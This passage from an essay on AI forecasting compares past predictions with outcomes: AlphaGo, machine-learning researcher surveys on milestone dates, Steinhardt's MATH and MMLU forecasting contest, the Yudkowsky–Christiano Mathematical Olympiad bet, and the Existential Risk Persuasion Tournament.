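Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published his analysis the day before the match with Lee. He called AlphaGo impressive but thought its success looked at least slightly less sudden given how much DeepMind had put into it.

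The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which suit neural networks. Brundage could not find another Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. Facebook's program used 64 graphics processors, and Crazy Stone used no graphics processors. DeepMind also published ratings for smaller versions of AlphaGo. The smallest, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points, which is amateur strength, to well over 3,000, which is professional strength. A player with an 800-point lead wins about 99% of games.

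Crazy Stone might still not have done as well on DeepMind's machines. Brundage wanted somebody to test this, but without that experiment he could not separate the effect of the hardware from that of better algorithms. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo was stronger with its new neural networks than without them, so hardware cannot be the whole explanation.

DeepMind's effort was also unusual in having 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook's had one or two. AlphaGo had a large collection of human games to learn from, and Brundage wondered how much it depended on them. AlphaGo Zero later showed that a program didn't need human games.

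Other Go programs were improving before AlphaGo's disclosure. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months, much faster than the one dan a year Bostrom had relied on. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, an online Go server, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but that the trend came from small teams with modest computers. Forecasters should have expected faster progress if somebody spent much more.

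Brundage's analysis explains the jump better than it shows that people could have predicted it. A forecaster in 2014 would also have had to predict that Google would pay for such a large effort on a board game. Brundage reports that about a year before the match, game-AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. They were right about the effect of a push, but had not said whether one would happen.

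One reader of Brundage's analysis argued that if a sudden increase in spending caused AlphaGo's jump, such jumps should be rarer in commercially valuable AI, where competition keeps any one developer from outspending the rest by so much. Another replied that very few groups were then trying to build general AI, and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them, so a similar funding gap was possible there.

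Brundage also forecast AlphaGo's rating for the coming match with Lee. He extrapolated from the relationship between its hardware and its rating to allow for the match's longer thinking time, and got about 3,500 points, roughly Lee's level. He expected DeepMind's improvements to the algorithm to add more, and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee about 240 points above his estimate.

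He was much less certain about what AlphaGo meant for AI outside games. He wrote that researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems, and that this did not imply much progress towards general ones. He found it "difficult to answer" whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant that was highly skilled with language and trained partly on the company's massive datasets.

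### What people later remembered

In his 2021 argument with Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a case in which superforecasters had done badly. Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Yudkowsky remembered them giving AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee, and said he had not disagreed at the time. A reader checked public forecasting sites, found figures of 65% and 64%, and called Yudkowsky's statement false. Yudkowsky replied that anybody could forecast on those sites and that he had meant superforecasters specifically. He linked to an example he thought he might have read in 2016.

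The example gives him some support. On Good Judgment Open, a superforecaster had put AlphaGo's chances at 10% and then lowered them to 5%, a surprisal of 4.3 bits. The superforecaster argued that chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, so five months was far too short for Go. They also accepted a professional's view that AlphaGo would stop improving if it mostly played against itself, which AlphaGo Zero later showed to be wrong. Another user knew less about Go but made a better argument. This user pointed out that DeepMind had chosen to hold the match in March and offered a $1 million prize, which would be odd if it expected to lose.

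A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, but admitted that the figure partly reflected "playing the game" on a site that keeps score. Two people are too few to establish what superforecasters as a group believed, but they do show that Yudkowsky's recollection may have had a real source.

The correction weakens the lesson Yudkowsky drew. If superforecasters had all been near 20%, AlphaGo would be a reason to trust them less about AI. But the crowd's forecast was 65%, which is mild evidence in favour of public forecasts, at least for the March match. His case is stronger for January, when forecasters had to change their minds sharply.

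People who knew Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagree about how they reacted. One commenter remembered everybody around MIRI being surprised that the result came in the 2010s and not a decade or two later, and thought anyone who regularly read machine-learning abstracts could easily have foreseen it. Someone who was in MIRI's office that week remembered no such shock, and said people there saw AlphaGo as an example of what they had long been warning about, though they had not predicted that exact event. A third person said the timing had been an important update for Yudkowsky and many others at MIRI.

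The last two accounts are compatible, since people can expect sudden leaps in AI and still be wrong about when one will happen. The strongest written evidence supports the third person on timing. Yudkowsky lost a bet against AlphaGo, and in his 2017 essay on AlphaGo Zero he wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo.

The commenter who claimed to have foreseen the result also described losing a bet. After the January disclosure, they had expected AlphaGo to win some games against Lee but lose the match. They had guessed roughly which technique would work, but had not expected Google to pay to scale it up so early.

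Others also foresaw the method but doubted it would work so well. In May 2014 a reader of the blog with the Wired extract asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go, but did not expect them to match the best programs. In Matthews's forum thread the following year, a user explained how a neural network could suggest moves for Monte Carlo search to examine, which is roughly what AlphaGo did. The user wrote that some people thought this might produce a professional-level program, but that it seemed "a bit of a leap of faith". Hsu had predicted the date well, but expected a method that nobody ended up using.

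The commenter admitted to deliberately keeping most predictions off the record, and apologised for making claims that nobody could check. Someone who says "I expected that" may have given the event a 30% chance or a 90% chance, a surprisal of 1.7 or 0.2 bits respectively. Without a probability recorded at the time, nobody can tell which, or how many other confident expectations the same person has forgotten because they turned out wrong.

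Even a written forecast can mislead if readers ignore its date. Good Judgment Open's page shows a final forecast of 98% that AlphaGo would win, but the question stayed open until 12 March, when Lee had already lost two games. A fair test needs a precise question and a probability recorded before the event. Yudkowsky and Christiano later supplied both when they disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

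## What researchers expected of games, robots and language

The forecasts about AlphaGo concerned a single match. The best record of what specialists expected across many tasks is a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016, about two months after Lee Sedol's defeat. They estimated when AI would be able to do 32 things, such as beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, fold laundry, write a school essay and prove publishable theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since repeated the survey three times, and another group ran a similar one in 2019.

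The list includes both bounded and open-ended tasks, so the answers show how much time researchers expected to pass between success at one kind and success at the other. Most of the dates they gave have now passed.

### The surveys

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about AI would not be especially likely to answer. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who did not reply, but the two groups came from a similar mix of regions.

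A random group of 24 to 52 people assessed each milestone, so the medians are rough. Respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within ten years and within longer periods. The two versions are logically equivalent, but they drew different answers. For human-level AI, respondents who were asked for the number of years gave earlier dates.

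*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 survey. The team contacted researchers with papers at the 2018 conferences, received replies from 20%, and used the forecasts of 296. They kept 18 of the 2016 milestones but asked when somebody would achieve each one and make it public, rather than when it would be feasible. Public achievement is easier to check and normally happens later. They also recontacted people from the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers.

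AI Impacts ran its later rounds in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the last only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations and 10% of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to invite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another concern, that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about their field.

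| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 296 | 20% before exclusions | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | – | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% before exclusions | 2042 |

In the AI Impacts rounds, human-level AI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For their new respondents, Zhang and colleagues required only that machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

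### Expected and actual dates

Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened. He used the median answers of people who were asked to name a year, whereas Grace and colleagues had combined both versions of the question into one pooled forecast. In his most striking example, researchers expected AI to write good history essays in 2023, and it did, but the pooled forecast for the same task was 2026, three years too late.

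The table sets both dates beside Alexander's grades for the milestones that involve games, robots, and language or code.

| Kind | Milestone | Median year named in 2016 | Pooled forecast | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Game | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Game | Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
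| Game | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2021 | 2023 | Not by 2023 |
| Game | Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have had | 2024.5 | 2034 | Not by 2023 |
| Game | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Game | Match a novice at a random game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2028 | Not by 2023 |
| Robot | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021.5 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
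| Robot | Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Robot | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2028 | Not by 2023 |
| Language | Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Language | Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Language | Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Language | Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
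| Language | Transcribe speech like a typical person | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Language | Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Language | Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Code | Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |

Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that games and robotics had advanced more slowly than researchers forecast in 2016, while language, including programming, had advanced faster.

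There is good evidence that AI reached language milestones earlier than researchers expected. All seven language and code milestones that Alexander marked as achieved came one to four years earlier than the pooled forecasts. Compared with the years that respondents named, five came early, the essay milestone came on time and the simple-questions milestone came a year late. The telephone banking and translation milestones were still unmet in 2023. Even if AI met both soon afterwards, neither can have been more than about a year early, so including them would make the average lead for language smaller than the 2023 grades suggest.

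The evidence about games is much weaker, and part of it comes from a grading error. Alexander's table describes the main Atari milestone as beating the best human players, but the researchers in 2016 were predicting when a program would outperform professional game testers. Zhang and colleagues count this as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, about five years earlier than the pooled forecast. The poker milestone was also reached slightly earlier than that forecast.

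Alexander marked the StarCraft II milestone as unmet, although AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. The milestone requires winning at least half of games against the best players in the world, which a place in the top league does not establish. If AlphaStar counts, this milestone was also met early.

That leaves Angry Birds and the test of quick learning on Atari as the clearest games where AI progressed more slowly than forecast. Researchers expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached, but in 2023 people were still better at it. Nobody knows how hard it was, though. A large laboratory with hundreds of staff could have made a serious attempt at any time, and the forecasts concerned what such a laboratory could do if it tried. Progress in computer Go had also looked slow until Google paid for AlphaGo.

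When Cotra and Piper described the pattern, laundry folding was the only robotics milestone that supported it, because the forecast dates for the Lego and running milestones had not yet arrived. The Lego date has since passed too. If a robot first matched a shop employee's folding in 2026, that would be about four years later than researchers expected.

Alexander also left open whether AI could match a novice at a random game within ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that milestone in 2026, the year respondents had forecast. It does not settle the question, because the milestone covers any computer game, including difficult ones.

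Researchers had therefore underestimated progress on language, while they had overestimated progress on some games and underestimated it on others. In 2016 they expected AI to win at poker, Angry Birds and StarCraft several years before it could give good answers to questions with no definite answer. AI gave good answers to such questions before it won at Angry Birds. Anyone who had predicted the order from how well defined each task was would have made the same mistake. However, the language tasks resemble games in that each takes a short time and the internet contains an enormous number of examples of people doing it.

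### How much depends on the grader

Zhang and colleagues judged that AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones by the start of 2022, Atari and poker. Alexander's dates put four before then, and only poker is on both lists. The other three are classifying images into new categories, turning a video into a 3D model, and writing the sorting program.

Alexander also graded inconsistently. In his table for the 2016 survey, he listed AI as able to transcribe speech as well as a person in 2022 and build 3D models from video in 2021, but in his table for the 2022 survey he listed both as not yet achieved.

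Even whether AI has met the sorting-program milestone is open to dispute. The 2016 respondents were told to assume that the system received only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on millions of lines of public code has had the standard sorting programs in its training data many times over. It passes only if "received" refers to its prompt and not also to its training.

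### Why the 2016 forecasts looked good and the 2022 ones did not

Alexander at first found the 2016 forecasts remarkably accurate. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six were late, so the researchers showed no overall bias. Only the Angry Birds milestone had fallen outside their 90% confidence interval. His table also includes three milestones that arrived up to a year after the median. Counting these as late brings the total to nine, but the forecasts still look fairly balanced.

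The next round of the survey changed Alexander's mind. In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions in the same words. By the time he graded their answers, nine milestones had come earlier than the new median dates and none had come late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is weaker evidence of a forecasting failure than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so any milestone that Alexander marked as achieved by 2023 had to be early, and none could yet be late. The eight that fell outside the interval are better evidence of a real failure. If the 32 forecasts were well calibrated, about three milestones should arrive before the date by which forecasters gave them a 10% chance, and those three should arrive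 over many years, not within the first few months.

In some of the eight cases, researchers gave a future date for something AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet researchers in 2022 expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected the sorting program and the grouping of new kinds of image in 2025, although by Alexander's grading AI had managed both in 2021. Respondents may have assumed that they wouldn't be asked about tasks AI had already done, and they may have reinterpreted the tasks as something harder.

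Alexander tested that excuse with the five milestones that he and his fellow judges thought ChatGPT was the first to reach. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, so these were not trick questions. Researchers had predicted that the milestones would take between four and ten years. Under AI Impacts' definition, the right answer was zero years, because a laboratory that released such a system three months later could clearly have built it within a year.

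One system met all five at once, though, so a researcher who had underestimated that system would have been wrong about every one. The 2022 survey is strong evidence that researchers did not foresee ChatGPT, but weaker evidence of how well they forecast AI in general than eight misses might suggest.

ChatGPT also helped the 2016 group's score. AI did not reach several of the milestones that made their forecasts look balanced until ChatGPT arrived late in the period. If Alexander had graded the forecasts in the summer of 2022, the researchers would have looked too optimistic about answering simple factual questions and sorting long lists of numbers, both of which they had expected AI to do by 2021.

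### Round numbers and dates that keep moving

Alexander suspects that many respondents were not really estimating dates. He cites Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that people always expect transformative AI in about thirty years. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might likewise say it is six years away because six years sounds about right. If AI can do the task by 2023, that answer looks prescient when given in 2016 but foolish when the same person repeats it in 2022.

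Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if respondents had again given the same number of years from the time of the survey, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

That does not show that half of the respondents' reasoning had no basis, because a forecaster who expects something in 2020 and finds in 2022 that it has not happened has to choose a later date. This explains several of the largest changes, such as those for StarCraft, laundry and telephone banking. Respondents also pushed their forecast for poker back by eight years, although a machine had already won, and that is much harder to excuse.

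The answers contain better evidence that people were choosing convenient numbers. The median forecast was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and exactly five years away for 16 of them in 2022. The 16 included the university-level Putnam mathematics contest, assembling Lego, and producing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. Researchers are unlikely to have separately worked out that such different tasks would take the same time.

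Round numbers also help explain why the researchers predicted the order of events poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to achieve each task and how soon it did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When half the tasks share one forecast date, the forecasts contain little information about which will come first.

The 2016 answers were not much better in this respect. Alexander judged that AI had achieved five of the 11 milestones (45%) that respondents had expected by 2023, and six of the 17 (35%) they had expected between 2024 and 2026. Counting Agent57 as a success on Atari would raise the second figure to 41%. Researchers could predict roughly how many milestones AI would reach in seven years, but could say very little about which ones.

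### Human-level AI in 2061 or in 2138

How the question was asked made the largest difference to forecasts of human-level AI in the 2016 survey. Most respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. Others first considered several particular jobs and then estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2138.

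Respondents expected full automation to come 77 years after human-level AI. Full automation here means that machines are able to do every job. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should come no later than human-level AI.

Alexander concluded that most respondents had never thought about the question and made up an opinion on the spot. People who work on computer vision or robot arms have no special reason to theorize about when AI will do everything. The list of jobs may also have made respondents think about the hardest parts of real work, which the abstract phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Both explanations may be right, and neither gives a reason to prefer the 2061 forecast to the 2138 one.

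The gap has narrowed to 56 years. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the dates were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, and AI Impacts still could not fully explain the difference.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to use judgment both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. For the main Atari milestone, for example, the 2016 answers give 2025 by Grace and colleagues' method but late 2033 by the method Zhang and colleagues used.

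When a survey question's wording stays the same, changes in the forecast are more informative than the dates themselves. Between 2016 and 2022, AlphaZero mastered chess, programs beat professionals at poker and game testers at Atari games, and GPT-3 appeared. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2059 over those six years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the following year, and the forecast in the next survey was 2047. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also found that respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028.

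Researchers as a group therefore treated the game results as almost no evidence about human-level AI, and changed their minds when they could talk to a language model. They had barely reacted to GPT-3, which suggests that a convincing product moved them more than the research behind it. The comparison is imperfect because each survey round reached mostly different people, and by 2024 AI Impacts was drawing names from six conferences and journals instead of two.

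Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts of the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. The group's date for human-level AI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could easily be chance in so small a group. The new respondents in 2019 expected 13 of the 18 milestones included in both surveys sooner than the 2016 group had. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a researcher's dates for the milestones and their date for human-level AI. Each researcher had forecast only three milestones, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. But if most researchers had regarded progress on specific tasks as a measure of progress towards general AI, the correlation should have been strong.

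### From contest problems to publishable theorems

Two of the milestones, taken together, come closest to measuring how long success on a bounded task precedes success on a similar open-ended one. The first is to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Its problems are very hard, but they have known solutions. The second is for AI to routinely choose and prove, without help, theorems that the top mathematics journals would publish.

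| Survey | Putnam competition | Publishable theorems | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, median year named | 2051 | 2066 | 15 years |
| 2016, pooled forecast | 2050 | 2059 | About 10 years |
| 2022, median year named | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

In 2016, researchers expected the contest to take 35 years and research mathematics 50, about 1.4 times as long. By 2022, they expected the contest to take five years and research 15, three times as long. The gap had shrunk from 15 years to 10, but they had come to see the contest as an ordinary near-term goal and research mathematics as clearly further off.

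The 2019 survey fits this change. Its respondents expected AI to master the Putnam competition 29.3 years sooner than the 2016 group had, but to prove publishable theorems only 11.9 years sooner. The gap between the two forecasts had therefore grown by about 17 years, and it narrowed again in 2022. Swings this large suggest that the figures are imprecise. In 2016, only 45 people answered the question about the competition, and 31 answered the question about theorems.

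In 2025, Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 26 years before the 2016 group expected AI to succeed at the Putnam competition. The contests are different, but the result makes the 2016 forecast of 2051 look much too late and the 2022 forecast about right. By 2026, AI systems had also begun to prove new theorems, though that is a long way from routinely choosing and proving ones that a top journal would accept.

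The ten-year gap that researchers expected in 2022 therefore remains untested. If AI reaches the second milestone before about 2030, they will have overestimated how much harder research is than contests. If AI reaches it in the late 2030s, they will have been roughly right.

The surveys also omit the most useful question, which is when researchers would expect AI to produce publishable theorems if they learned that it had just mastered the contest. The gap between the two median dates doesn't answer this. Someone who expected AI to master the contest in 2051 and sees it do so around 2025 has learned that AI is better at mathematics than they thought, and should probably expect publishable theorems sooner too. How much sooner depends on how much they think the two tasks rely on the same abilities. Between 2016 and 2022, the median dates became earlier by similar amounts, 24 and 29 years.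 This could mean that researchers thought the tasks were closely linked, or that they had become more optimistic about AI in mathematics generally.

Research mathematics is an unusually favourable case of open-ended work, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The 2016 respondents were far more pessimistic about research in their own field. Their median estimates for automating the job of an AI researcher ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. Part of that delay may come from asking about an occupation instead of a task, as with the estimates of 2061 and 2138. But the same respondents expected AI to be able to drive trucks in 10 to 13 years, so asking about a job does not always produce a distant date.

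## How forecasts of language-model progress turned out

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Gwern disagreed about which signs should have led people to expect capable language models. Ajeya Cotra, who was then deciding on grants for AI research, and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that hardly anyone had expected them. They said that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people had underestimated how far language models would advance in 2022 and 2023. If they are right, no theory about games or scaling had helped many people make accurate forecasts.

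Part of the evidence that recent progress was surprising comes from researchers' own accounts. Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in 2023 that "the giant leap" made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in an interview that year that he used to think anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard. Cotra had also heard privately from many academics that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised them, even after they had seen ChatGPT.

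Statements like these are weaker evidence than forecasts because the speakers didn't record probabilities in advance. People who expected ChatGPT had less reason to say so, and reporters had less reason to quote them. Hofstadter was also recalling an earlier view when he said "hundreds of years." Cotra and Piper therefore relied mainly on surveys of researchers and on a forecasting contest that began more than a year before ChatGPT.

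### The contest on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started the contest in August 2021. He used Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. They gave probabilities across the full range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check how likely they had thought the actual result was.

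Two of the tests were for language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians, and it is not multiple-choice. Computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model in January 2021 scored about 7%. The test's creators wrote that scores were rising very slowly with model size, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. At least one person told them that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Gopher later scored 60%, looked easier. GPT-3 had scored 44%, compared with 25% for guessing.

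| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had considered both results extremely unlikely. They had thought it very unlikely that any model would pass even 20% on MATH. Their errors on the other two tests were smaller. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool it.

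The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) notes that the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the official record would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic. They would still have badly underestimated the speed of progress, since they did not expect scores of around 50% until 2025.

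Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range of scores they could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the true score without this limit, but he did not think his MATH forecast would have. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then, but a model reached that score in 2022.

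Steinhardt's own expectations were less accurate. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. He believed most of his colleagues expected even less progress, although none of them seems to have recorded a forecast. One reader suggested afterwards that everyone should have looked at how scores on earlier tests had changed soon after their release. On a language test called LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

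Steinhardt did much better with his next forecasts, which he published in July 2022 after an hour's discussion with his research group. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither was far from what he expected.

Steinhardt's reasoning was also mostly right. He expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because models were getting larger, and GPT-4 confirmed this. For MATH, he listed most of the improvements that happened but forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 72.5% on MMLU, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should give about 74%.

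He ranked the crowd on Metaculus about level with himself, and Hypermind last. That ranking depends on two test scores from a single year. One participant reported staying out of the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. Outsiders were partly guessing what companies had already built and when they would announce it.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

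In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term event that they would forecast differently because of their views on AI progress. They settled on whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under the usual time limits. The IMO is a contest for school students, who attempt six problems over two days, each worth seven points. DeepMind's systems later did well in it.

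Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal. He gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years under the same limits. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, gave at least 16% for a gold medal and no figure for the hardest problem. Christiano published the terms early in 2022 and invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, so that whoever was right would earn more credit. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

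In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. None of them solved problem 6, usually the hardest. Taking the two forecasts as 8% and 16%, the surprisals are

−log₂ 0.08 ≈ 3.6 bits for Christiano and −log₂ 0.16 ≈ 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky.

The one-bit difference is a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally on this subject should now favour Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had worked out both figures in advance.

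He also warned people not to take them too seriously, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully. Yudkowsky won the bet, though he had considered the event unlikely. Christiano was right that no AI would solve the hardest problem within the contest's time limits in any of those four years. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in 2024, but took far longer than contestants are allowed. Yudkowsky had not offered a competing forecast, so this result can't be used to compare their forecasting.

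The result was also very close, since five complete solutions are worth 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold in 2025. One lost point would have meant a silver medal and a win for Christiano, though the AI's abilities would have been almost the same. Christiano had said that bronze or silver would not surprise him, and had put their chances at roughly 20%.

Several readers doubted in 2022 that the contest would test general reasoning. One, who had helped choose problems for a similar competition, thought existing software could already handle most of the geometry problems if someone translated them into algebra. In a lucky year such as 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without being able to handle unfamiliar problems. A general model, Gemini, was among the systems that reached the gold standard in 2025. That makes the result better evidence of broad ability than the bet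 required, but neither man had given a separate probability for a general model.

Other forecasts from early 2022 were closer to the outcome. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a new market on the question stood at 58% before one trader pushed it down to 40%. At 40%, the gold medal has a surprisal of only 1.3 bits. Prices were erratic, so this is weak evidence that a crowd knew better, but it counts against the claim that everybody was badly surprised. One commenter on the bet also believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano thought most academics in AI would have agreed with him.

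After the result, another commenter argued that anyone could have predicted it from models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. OpenAI's o3 could do 20-minute software tasks with 80% reliability. Three doublings would bring that to 160 minutes, which is more than the average of 90 minutes per problem that IMO contestants have. Readers pointed out that the argument assumes results on software carry over to mathematics, and that the commenter chose the doubling time after seeing the answer.

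### The Persuasion Tournament

A much larger group forecast the same event in a contest held from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

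Four of those questions were about progress in AI. They covered the Olympiad and scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test with questions about long passages of text. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the surprisals are calculated from them.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal | AI experts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
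| Gold at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

The experts gave the gold medal almost the same probability as Christiano did. The superforecasters gave it about a quarter of that, although by then they could have known about the jump on MATH. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate AI again.

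Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the four outcomes gives about 65 in favour of the experts, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, and better language models raised all the scores together. The experts clearly did better on AI, though by much less than a ratio of 65 implies.

Experts seem to have expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, and this, rather than greater knowledge of AI, may explain their advantage on the AI questions. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse there. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

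Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so these results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem. The results also do not show that extending a trend would have predicted the jump on MATH.

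### Errors in both directions, 2025 and 2026

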